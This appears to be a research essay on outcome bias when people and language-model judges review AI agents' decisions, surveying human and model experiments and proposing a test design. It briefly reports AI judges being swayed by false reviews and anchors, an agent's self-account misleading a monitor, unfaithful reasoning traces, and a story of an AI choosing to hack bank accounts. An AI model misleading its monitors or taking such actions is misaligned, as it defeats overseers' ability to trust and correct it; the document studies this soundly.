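### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people. Each person read about only one outcome, as a reviewer normally would. Ratings averaged 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect was d = 1.10 when the physician had decided and d = 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are two to three times the average d = 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias, but they come from a single story. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists no other replication of the 1988 study.

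Even when the operation failed, the average rating stayed above zero, so most of the change was in how strongly people approved. On the rating scale, 2 meant "correct, all things considered" and 1 meant that the opposite choice would have been reasonable too. People disagreed more after a failure. When a physician had decided and the operation failed, the average rating was 0.45 with a standard deviation of 1.55, so many participants must have called the decision incorrect. If only one person reviews an AI agent's decision after a bad result, the judgment therefore depends heavily on who that person is.

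The replication differed from the original on whether outcomes should count. Most participants in the replication thought outcomes should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people said outcomes probably or definitely should not count, and even they rated the decision an average of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. The students in the 1988 original had rated pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended, which may have made it obvious that the ending was irrelevant. The 2023 participants had just rated one decision with one ending, and may have been defending their rating. Some may also have taken "the outcome" to include the outcomes that were possible beforehand. In any case, an organization can't assume that its reviewers already agree with the ex ante standard.

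Neither experiment included a group that did not learn the outcome, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from punishing bad luck and how much from rewarding good luck. Rewarding good luck would be a problem for AI developers too, since an agent that takes a bad risk that happens to turn out well may receive a better review than it deserves.

Evidence that chance outcomes change ethical judgments is weaker. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported such an effect in 2010 and found it was stronger when people could identify the victim. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* later did not find the effect in its main analysis, which was planned in advance.

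### Why a bad result makes a decision look worse

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. When little else is known, a bad result is a fair sign of a bad decision, and people may keep applying that rule after they have all the facts, when it no longer fits. A bad result also draws attention to the arguments against the decision. In the second experiment, participants rated the importance of arguments for and against each choice. They rated the arguments for physicians' surgery decisions as more important after success. There was no clear difference for patients' decisions or for testing, so attention explains only part of the bias.

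Some participants treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Others may have doubted that the decision maker knew only what the experimenters described. Baron and Hershey concede this but argue that the judgment would still be biased if the judge had no good reason for that doubt. A reviewer of an AI agent could make the same mistake by suspecting, without evidence in the record, that the agent knew more.

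### Anesthesiologists and identical care

Expertise does not seem to protect reviewers from outcome bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, replacing a temporary one with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse. The cases covered eight classes of anesthetic complications.

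The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The reviewers were judging the kind of work they did themselves, against their own profession's standard.

The result also mattered for research on malpractice claims. According to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the anesthesia safety foundation APSF, researchers had been studying old claims since 1985 to learn what caused injuries and how often poor care contributed. Independent reviewers made those judgments. If reviewers rate care as worse whenever the injury is worse, such a study will overstate the connection between poor care and serious injury. A database of AI incidents could have the same flaw if its reviewers know how much damage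 each incident caused.

Caplan and colleagues did not tell the reviewers how risky each choice had been. Knowing that an injury was permanent may have made the danger look more obvious (hindsight bias) or made taking the same risk seem less forgivable (outcome bias). The experiment shows how much knowing about the injury can affect experts' judgments, but it cannot separate the two biases.

### Moral luck

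Philosophers discuss a version of this problem that Thomas Nagel called resultant moral luck. Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, describes two people who drive home after drinking too much. Both hit a patch of ice and slide into a tree. One does no serious damage, while the other hits and injures a child. Many people feel the second driver deserves more blame. But both were equally reckless, and if people deserve blame only for what they can control, they deserve equal blame.

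If results make people more blameworthy, blaming the second driver more is not an error, and "outcome bias" is the wrong name for it. But someone reviewing an AI agent's interpretation of a request only has to judge whether it was reasonable given what the agent could have known when it decided. A reviewer who thinks results matter morally can still agree that the interpretation was reasonable and argue separately about compensation.

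Levy thinks people treat harm as a sign of bad intentions. Intentions are hard to observe, and wrongdoers have reason to disguise deliberate harm as an accident. Humans may therefore have evolved to blame anyone who causes harm, as a rough way of catching those who meant it. Since this response is automatic, it persists even when people are told that both drivers had the same state of mind. Levy concludes that we should set the intuition aside when we have better evidence about what the person was thinking. He admits that the evolutionary account is somewhat speculative, and discusses hindsight bias as an alternative explanation.

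### How much of the blame runs through the estimated risk

Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) tested the hindsight explanation in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In their first experiment, 169 people read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who housed her workers near a river that had flooded two years earlier. She expected no flood that year, so she spent the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version, the river stayed low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" flooded the houses, and a worker and his two children died.

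Participants rated how likely the flood had been and whether Ms. Russel had good reason to expect no flood. They also rated her negligence (whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk), her blame and how much punishment she deserved. When the story ended in deaths, they thought the flood had been more likely and Ms. Russel more negligent, although the story said that nobody saw the storm coming. They also blamed her more (d = 0.70) and thought she deserved more punishment (d = 1.18).

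Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate judgments. Ratings of Ms. Russel's negligence and of how much reason she had to expect a flood together accounted for nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame, and the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. The same ratings accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment, and the rest was direct. So people seemed to blame Ms. Russel more because they thought she should have known better, but to punish her more largely because people had died.

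The finding on blame is weaker than it looks, because a sample of 169 could easily miss a modest direct effect and mediation analysis cannot establish which judgment came first. As in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood trial, participants may have decided on blame first and then chosen ratings to match, even though the probability questions came before the blame question.

### Showing people both endings

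A within-subject design, in which the same people judge both versions, helps show whether they endorse the effect of the outcome. If participants think results ought to matter, they should rate the unlucky farmer more harshly even when they also judge the lucky one. If they rate the two equally, the gap that appeared when separate groups each judged one farmer was probably a mistake by their own standards.

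When 84 people saw the two farmers side by side, the outcome's effect on blame fell from d = 0.70 to 0.49, and its effect on punishment fell from 1.18 to 0.63. More than 60% blamed the farmers equally, and 49% gave them equal punishment. About 80% gave both the same probability of a flood, within five points on a 100-point scale. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not think outcomes should change judgments of probability or negligence, and more tentatively conclude the same about blame. An earlier study by Kneer and Machery (2019) also found that the vast majority of participants blamed a lucky and an unlucky person equally when they could compare the two.

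Some people may have matched their answers only to look consistent. And a reviewer of an AI incident normally has one run with one ending, the situation where the effect was larger.

These results seem to conflict with Baron and Hershey's, where a bad outcome lowered ratings even though the probability was fixed. Participants may have privately doubted the stated 8%, but they had less reason to doubt the odds on a fair roulette wheel. The questions also differed, with Baron and Hershey asking about the quality of a decision and Kneer and Skoczeń asking about blame and punishment. A bad outcome probably affects judgments both directly and by making the harm seem more likely in hindsight, with the balance depending on what people are asked to judge.

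### What each explanation predicts about a remedy

The cause of the bias affects which remedies should work:

| Explanation | If the reviewer knows the outcome and the correct probability | If the reviewer sees two cases that differ only in outcome | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm raises the estimated risk | The bias mostly disappears | The verdicts match | A reliable estimate of the risk |
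| People respond to the harm itself | The bias remains | The verdicts differ | Hiding the outcome |
| Harm serves as a sign of bad intentions | The bias remains | The intuition persists, but the reviewer can overrule it | Better evidence of the agent's reasoning, and a rule to prefer it |

If the first explanation fully accounted for the effect, a developer could let reviewers see the damage as long as someone else supplied the probability, p. Kneer and Skoczeń's results give this approach some support, since having an expert state the probability worked best among the remedies they tried. But Baron and Hershey's results with gambles suggest this would not be enough. Hiding the outcome should work under all three explanations, because each begins with the reviewer learning of the harm.

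Levy's explanation applies to AI in a particular way, because a reviewer often has the agent's written reasoning, which nobody has for a drunk driver. If that reasoning faithfully described how the agent reached its decision, the reviewer would have little need to infer the agent's intentions from the damage. But Ezell and colleagues warn that it isn't always faithful, so a suspicious reviewer has some excuse for relying on the result.

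### Whether people judge machines more by results

César Hidalgo and colleagues ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans reacted to the same event with either a person or a machine responsible. In one scenario an excavator accidentally dug up a grave, and in another a tsunami alert failed to reach a coastal town. Hidalgo reports in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people were less forgiving of machines than of people in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt.

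The researchers then built a statistical model that used how harmful and how intentional an action seemed to predict how morally wrong people would find it. Wrongness rose almost entirely with harm (H) for machines' actions, but with harm multiplied by intention (H × I) for people's actions. Suppose harm and intention both run from 0 to 1. Ignoring the model's other terms, an accident with H = 0.9 and I = 0.1 would score 0.09 for a person and 0.9 for a machine. Hidalgo summarizes this as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

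If reviewers judged AI agents this way, they would judge an agent harshly for misreading a request, almost regardless of how reasonable its reading was. An honest misreading resembles an accident, and a lack of intention reduces the blame for an accident when a person causes it but not when a machine does.

However, the model is not a direct test of outcome bias, because its harm ratings come from many scenarios in which both the actions and the damage differ. To find out whether luck affects how people judge a machine, an experimenter has to keep the action the same and change only the result.

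Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. Some participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and others read that Jarvis did not. In the harmful ending, a dry season left the fertilizer undiluted and many people fell ill. In the harmless ending, heavy rain diluted it and nobody was affected.

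Participants thought the action about equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot had done it. What Jarvis knew strongly affected ratings of both wrongness and blame. The outcome had a small effect on wrongness ratings and no significant overall effect on blame, because the robot's results went in the opposite direction. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

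Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people want to find a human who can take responsibility, so they play down the robot's guilt to keep looking for one. When nobody is harmed, they don't need to look. Stuart and Kneer also warn that if people blame AI systems less when more harm follows, systems that learn from such feedback could come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm.

The inverse effect needs confirmation. The 513 participants were split across 12 versions of the story, so each version had only about 43 readers. The drop in blame for the robot was barely significant when it knew of the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). There was stronger evidence that outcomes affected blame for robots differently than for humans and companies (p < 0.001). The results do not support the idea that a bad outcome counts more heavily against a machine.

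### Ascribing recklessness to a robot

Stuart and Kneer also asked participants whether Jarvis knew the groundwater would become polluted and whether Jarvis wanted that to happen. They treated knowledge of the risk as a measure of recklessness. Participants ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the employee or the company. The main exception was that when Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants ascribed less knowledge to the robot than to the human, although both stories stated that Jarvis knew.

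Stuart and Kneer tested whether people meant only figuratively that the robot "knew" by offering alternative wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information that". Participants did not favor these more cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the human. Reviewers may therefore talk about what an AI agent knew or wanted as they would about a colleague, and judge it reckless for the same reasons.

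Studies differ on whether people blame machines more than humans. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Hong (2020) in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the amount of harm. That fits Hidalgo's account better than theirs. The type of event may explain some of the difference. Hong and Hidalgo studied accidents, while in Stuart and Kneer's study Jarvis chose to use the fertilizer, sometimes knowing what it would do. Most misread requests are closer to accidents, so Stuart and Kneer's result should not reassure us much about them.

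### When the user leaves the method open

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which a user gives an AI system an underspecified request to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants, using scales from 0 to 100, gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses, by 68 to 38.

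Further experiments changed who chose the method, and then swapped the roles of the human and the AI:

| Story | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User tells AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts | 57 | 87 |
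| AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction left the method open, most of the blame went to whoever chose the method. But the AI got less blame than a person who made the same choice (74 versus 94), and the user who gave the vague instruction got more blame than an AI that gave one (50 versus 26). Carro and Lagnado attribute much of this pattern to people seeing an AI as less autonomous than a person, and so more dependent on its instructions.

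Participants gave the AI a foreseeability rating of 52 when the user had told it to hack and 69 when it had chosen to, although the hacking and the losses were the same. A reviewer estimating p may likewise credit an agent with more foresight merely because the request left it a choice.

The way a report describes the system can also affect who gets blamed. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had left the method open fell from 50 to 28, although the user's instruction was the same. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the ratings of such a user, but left the AI's largely unchanged.

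Every version of the story ended with stolen money, so these experiments cannot show how the outcome affected the ratings. Hacking bank accounts is also far outside any reasonable reading of "make money". People might divide the blame differently if the agent had made a plausible guess.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people misjudge which decision caused a failure. In a naval strategy game, 26 players divided aircraft between attack and defense with advice from two AI agents, and saw their final score only after a series of decisions. Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones. They often failed to identify which decisions had caused the bad result, and tended to blame one of the two AI agents. The sample was small and the players were revising their own strategy, so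 this is weak evidence about reviewers. But a reviewer who knows that a run with several AI agents ended badly could similarly blame the wrong agent or the wrong decision.

### From robot stories to expert review

The participants in the robot and hacking experiments read short stories and had no special knowledge of AI. An expert reviewing a language-model agent may have to read hundreds of tool calls and must explain the verdict. Caplan and colleagues' study of anesthesiologists is better evidence of how experts judge, and knowing about the injury changed many of the anesthesiologists' verdicts.

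The stories also state what the agent knew. Stuart and Kneer's participants read that Jarvis knew, or did not know, about the pollution. The record of an AI run is rarely that clear, so the reviewer must infer what the agent noticed from its actions and written reasoning. The damage can more easily influence that inference, so a bad result could affect judgments more in real reviews than in the stories.

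The question in a technical review is also different. Asking how much blame a robot deserves prompts people to wonder whether a robot can deserve any, and who should be held responsible instead. Reviewers ask whether a careful agent could have acted on a reading, which doesn't raise those issues. The inverse outcome effect, if it is real at all, may therefore disappear in such a review.

It is also unclear whether Hidalgo's finding applies to language models. Excavators and tsunami alerts give no reasons, so people have little except the damage to judge them by. A language-model agent writes out its reasons in ordinary English, so reviewers may judge its intentions, as they would a person's. This would help an agent whose reasoning showed care and hurt one that had written "probably safe to delete" shortly before a loss.

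A developer should expect outcome bias in its reviewers, since the effect appears in judgments of medical cases, of gambles with known odds and, mixed with hindsight bias, among experts judging their own field. The size of the effect for AI agents is unknown. The evidence does not support a further correction for harsher judgment of machines, because findings conflict on whether people judge machines more or less harshly than humans.

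## What happens when AI judges are told how a run ended

Many of the reviewers that grade AI agents are now language models. Agents produce more long, technical records than people have time to read, so developers have a model read and score each one. Some judges see only the text of the record, while agentic judges also have tools, so they can open the database or run the code the agent worked on.

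Grading software often shows the judge how the run ended. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a default in some current systems. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), the prompt usually contains other hints too, such as a note from an earlier human reviewer or a label from a cheaper first screening. Outcome bias in people is well documented. There is little direct evidence on whether models judge an agent's decisions more harshly after a bad result, but several experiments have tested closely related questions.

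### Adding the final verdict to the record

Yan and colleagues collected 1,255 runs in which a coding agent received Python software with an unfixed bug. The agent had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once someone fixed it. It could read files, search the code and run its tests, but not see the fix.

The evaluation software ran each submitted test once on the buggy code. The test failed in 722 runs, as it should, and passed in 186. In the other 347 runs, the test could not run or the agent submitted nothing. A developer would normally see this first result, but it is only partly informative because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

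Yan and colleagues therefore added a check using material that neither the agent nor the judge saw. They applied the real fix and checked whether the test passed, repeated that step, and then checked whether the test still failed after an unrelated change. Only 208 of the 1,255 runs (16.6%) met all these conditions.

The main judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model. It rated each record's work from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including grounding and specificity, and was never asked for a prediction. It then rated the same records again with only a statement of the first verdict added.

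To measure how well the scores separated good tests from bad ones, Yan and colleagues used a statistic called AUC. Pick one run at random that passed the sealed check and one that did not. If S₊ and S₋ are their scores, then

AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋).

The AUC is the chance that the judge scored the good run higher than the bad one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Telling the main judge the verdict raised its AUC from 0.728 to 0.831, a gain of 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.149). The AUC of a smaller judge that reasoned before scoring rose by 0.071. Showing the main judge the real fix, or hiding all the tool outputs, made no clear difference.

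The gain is in predicting success, and it does not by itself show bias. The verdict is good evidence about whether a test works. No test outside the 722 could pass the sealed check, so a judge that knows the verdict can safely mark down the other 533 runs. A scorer that never opened a record, and simply gave high marks to those 722, would reach an AUC of about 0.75. That is slightly better than the judge that read everything without the verdict. (Yan and colleagues report 0.668 for the verdict alone, but their model had to predict each software project from the others, which is harder.)

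However, the score is supposed to describe how well the agent worked, and part of it now reflects how the run ended. Anyone who later uses it as evidence about the agent's care will unknowingly count the ending too. We cannot tell from the AUC whether carefully done runs lost marks after a bad verdict, which is what outcome bias would mean here.

Adding the judge's blind scores to a model that already used the run's verdict and cost improved predictions by 0.050 AUC. Scores from four smaller judges gave no clear improvement. The main judge did about as well without the tool outputs, so it may have relied on the agent's own account of its work. Such an account can mislead a monitor, as happened in one of Claude's 2026 incidents.

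### Showing the judge what happened next

The rest of a record can reveal how a run ended even without a stated verdict. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, using a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. Six models scored from 0 to 1 whether a particular action had usefully contributed to the goal. They saw the run only up to that action in the "Prefix" condition and the whole run in the "Hindsight" condition. The researchers masked any label saying whether the task had succeeded.

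The test used moments when the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. The mean score from JEV, a commercial model that answers with a choice or a score instead of prose, rose from 0.41 with Prefix to 0.59 with Hindsight for the same actions. The other five models' scores also rose.

Even with the label masked, a judge that sees the heated mug arrive on the table can tell that the task succeeded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a full record may suggest the result. All the runs in this comparison had succeeded, so some of the rise in scores could have come from judges favoring runs that ended well. Without failed runs, we can't tell whether the same actions would have scored lower if the task had failed.

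But hindsight also corrected mistakes. In one run, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these scores:

| Action | Prefix | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time, learning nothing new | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
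| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

When JEV saw only the prefix, it rewarded the mistake and gave little credit to the steps that repaired it. Once it knew the run had succeeded, its score for the mistake fell and its score for the pointless look hardly changed. If knowing about the success had simply made the whole run look better, every score would have risen.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small model with reinforcement learning, adding JEV's score for each action to the outcome reward. The outcome reward alone gives every action in a run the same credit, including the useless ones. The model completed 82.9% of the household tasks when JEV was given whole runs and 78.3% when it was given only prefixes. Training on outcomes alone gave 72.8%, a figure Liu and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

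The results also depended on which question the judge had to answer. When JEV had access to whole runs but estimated whether the task would succeed, the trained model completed only 69.3% of tasks. Once the ending is visible, that question has nearly the same answer for every action in a run. The better question was whether the action had helped, and it came with a reminder that "later failure does not erase earlier useful progress."

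So hindsight helps a judge assign credit. That doesn't make it suitable for judging reasonableness, because whether an action helped depends on what happened later, while reasonableness depends on what the agent could have known when it acted. In the mug task, the agent could have worked out from the instruction that it had to heat the mug first, so the rest of the run only helped the judge notice this. But the loss in the test-data example was new information. A developer could reasonably train on Hindsight scores and still use only the prefix to decide whether a reading was reasonable.

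### False reviews and earlier scores

Judges also respond to other people's opinions of a run. Brown and colleagues gave agentic judges a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and determined with confidence that the agent had left requirements unmet or, in other cases, that it had met them all. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge checked, found all 200, and still failed the run in deference to the expert.

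False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five sets of tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run changed about one correct verdict in ten. Confident assertions had the most effect, and a note asking the judge to check for a problem had much less.

Having tools did little to keep the note from swaying the judges. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it to match the note. Those two judges also reversed themselves more often when they investigated for longer, though this may be because harder cases take longer to investigate and leave judges easier to sway.

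This is not outcome bias, because the note contained a false opinion, while the damage in an incident is usually real. But a judge that reads a misbehavior report before reading the record first sees a confident claim of failure, the kind of cue that had the strongest effect in these experiments.

Brown and colleagues added a line warning the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With this warning, the note overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But it also corrected fewer of the wrong ones, 12% instead of 30%.

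Seeing a number beforehand can similarly shift an AI judge's scores, an effect called anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave its "prior score", which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this information, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

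They tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summarization task:

| Instruction to the judge | Score without prior-score information | Score with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | 0.429 |
| Analyze each criterion step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | 0.633 |
| Disregard prior scores | 4.500 | 4.043 | 0.457 |

Neither remedy reduced the effect. Step-by-step analysis raised the score when there was no anchor but barely changed the anchored score, so the gap widened. The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for compliance. A wrong earlier label cut accuracy by 7.8 percentage points under the standard prompt but had no average effect with the warning. Developers who want to rely on a warning therefore have to test it with their own judges and cases.

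### Letting a model consult a blinded copy

Fischhoff's students could not answer as if they did not know the ending, and models have similar trouble ignoring facts about people. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the race and gender of the person involved, and also got each model's answer with those details removed. That answer shows what the model would have decided without the information, which can't be observed in a human reviewer who already has it.

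When GPT-4.1 was shown race and gender, its answers differed from its blind answers, given without that information, by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions reduced some of the systematic favoritism toward particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Placing a redacted version of the case in the same conversation still left a difference of 7.25.

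Unlike a person, however, a model can consult a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy, which received only that prompt. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers then came closer to the blind answers than under any other method, and no longer clearly favored any group.

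The models were less reliable at doing the blinding themselves. When instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and about a third of its prompts to the copy still contained gendered pronouns. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else. They accepted the blinded copy's answer more often when it favored the user, which suggests that a judge told about the harm might also overrule a blind verdict that conflicts with its own. The override would still be visible, because both answers would be recorded.

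Christian and Mazor did not test knowledge of outcomes. This information may be harder to remove than a person's gender, because much of what follows a decision can hint at the outcome.

### How chance failures affect what models write

The closest test of outcome bias in models is Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which covered 11 models. Each model read a short scripted run in which an agent chose between two tools, one that had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past uses and one that had succeeded in 50% to 70%. The experimenter assigned the run's result, so a sound choice could fail by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model was given the lesson and both tools' full track records, and picked a tool.

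Sessions that read a lesson written after the better tool had failed by chance picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note instead. Some of this may be sensible caution, since a recent failure can mean that a tool is broken. The effect was 18.1 percentage points when the track record left that possibility open, and 4.2 points when it included a statement that failures were independent. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no corresponding effect.

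Models differed a good deal. Six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly judged an interpretation more harshly when the run ended badly by chance. For five others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

The instruction for writing lessons may have contributed, since after a failure it included a request for recovery procedures, which encourages the model to find something to fix. Using one neutral instruction for both outcomes, with permission to conclude that nothing needed to change, cut the 11.6% to 3.1%. Asking the model to judge whether the decision was "sound given only what was known before the outcome" cut it to 7.5%. A review form that opens with "What did the agent do wrong?" could create the same problem.

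Nakayashiki measured which tool a model chose next, but a model might write a bad lesson without judging the original decision unreasonable. An earlier paper, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), measured such judgments more directly by repeating, with language models, a human study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki, the models showed much larger effects than people did. Those models are now several generations old, and the cases concerned human conduct. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested whether models' estimates shifted toward a true value after they had seen it, which is little evidence of how they judge conduct.

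*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated one of Jaeger's studies of negligence with language models as the participants, and collected 5,529 usable judgments of four accidents. It examined the cost of precautions and whether people commonly took them, but did not compare the accidents with otherwise identical cases in which nobody was hurt.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked a model whether an agent's interpretation of a request was reasonable while keeping the agent's record the same and varying only the harm that resulted.

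The researchers would write 200 records of agents acting on underspecified requests, each ending just after the decision point. Each reading would be reasonable on the evidence in the record. Every record would also have a twin with one change that makes the reading unreasonable, such as a log line showing that a colleague used the second table yesterday. The judge would read each record with four different endings, using a fresh session each time:

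| Version | Sentence added to the test-data record |
|---|---|
| No ending | None |
| Irrelevant | The session closed at 4:10 p.m. |
| Harmless | Nobody turned out to need the second table. |
| Harmful | The developer needed the second table and spent 200 minutes rebuilding it. |

In half of the sessions, the prompt would also state the risk, for instance that developers need 20 of every 1,000 such tables. This would separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey did with people. The judge would decide whether the reading was reasonable by the ex ante standard. In separate sessions, it would estimate the chance that the reading was wrong, so that its verdict could not influence the estimate.

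Let U(o) be the share of the 200 reasonable readings that the judge calls unreasonable when the ending is o. The main measure is

B = U(harmful) − U(harmless).

An unbiased judge would have a B of about zero. When the prompt states the risk, a B clearly above zero would count as outcome bias. Suppose that, out of 200 readings, the judge called 30 unreasonable only with the harmful ending and 10 only with the harmless one. Then B = 20/200 = 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes zero and so would show bias. Comparing these results with the version with no ending would show how much of the bias comes from punishing bad luck and how much from rewarding good luck, which the human experiments on surgery could not do.

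To measure hindsight bias, the researchers could adapt Fischhoff's third experiment and ask the judge to predict the average estimate from sessions in which no ending was shown. The judge would show hindsight bias if it predicted a higher average after seeing a harmful ending than after seeing a harmless one.

A judge could also score B = 0 by condemning everything. This happened in Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tested judges on a simulated customer-support desk by inserting a single fault into otherwise correct runs. A small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also all 100 of the correct ones. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of matching correct runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. The same correction works here:

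D = U(unreasonable twins) − U(reasonable originals), with the ending held fixed.

A good judge would have a large D and a B close to zero. "Close" should be defined in advance, for example as a confidence interval for B that lies entirely within 5 percentage points of zero. A test with 200 records can meet that standard if no more than about one verdict in ten changes between the two endings. Repeated answers about the same record should not count as extra cases, because they don't show how the judge would treat other records.

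The experiment would take 3,200 verdicts per judge, plus the sessions on probability. Nakayashiki made about 124,000 model calls for $543. Each call in this experiment would cost more because agent records are much longer than those prompts, but a small research group should still be able to afford the total.

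## When a bad outcome should count

An experiment like that would treat any effect of a harmful outcome on the verdict as bias. This is fair when the judge has the agent's full record up to the decision point. Reviewers often have less, and then a harmful outcome is some evidence of carelessness, because careless agents cause harm more often than careful ones.

### Harm as evidence of carelessness

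Suppose a reviewer knows only that an agent acted on an underspecified request and that harm followed. Call a decision careless if the agent acted on an unreasonable reading. Say that 20% of such decisions are careless, and that harm follows 10% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives

P(careless | harm) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.036 ≈ 56%.

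If 200 of 1,000 decisions are careless and lead to 20 harms, while the other 800 are careful and lead to 16, then 20 of the 36 harms follow carelessness. A harm therefore raises the chance that a decision was careless from 20% to about 56%. A harmless outcome is much weaker evidence, lowering that chance only from 20% to about 19%.

The size of the change depends on how much more often harm follows careless decisions than careful ones. Here harm follows 10% of careless decisions and 2% of careful ones, so a harmful outcome raises the odds of carelessness fivefold, from 1:4 to 5:4.

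All of this is consistent with the ex ante standard, because harm does not itself make a reading unreasonable and can only be evidence that the reading was already unreasonable when the AI chose it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the reviewer also has the record. For simplicity, assume carelessness leads to harm in only one way: the agent deletes a table without checking when anyone last used it. Careless agents skip this check 90% of the time. Careful agents skip it 10% of the time, perhaps because the database doesn't store those dates. Harm follows 11% of deletions without the check and 1% of deletions with it. These figures give the same rates of harm as before, since 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% for careless agents and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% for careful ones.

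The chance that the decision was careless is then:

| What the reviewer knows from the record | Ending unknown | Harm followed | Harm followed, but the reviewer counts it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 56% | n/a |
| The agent skipped the check | 69% | 69% | 92% |
| The agent ran the check | 3% | 3% | 12% |

Without the record, harm was evidence that the agent had skipped the check. Once the reviewer can see whether the agent checked, the harm adds no further evidence, because an unchecked deletion goes wrong 11% of the time whether the agent was careless or had a good excuse. A reviewer who finds the skipped check and then multiplies the odds by five again because of the harm has counted the same evidence twice.

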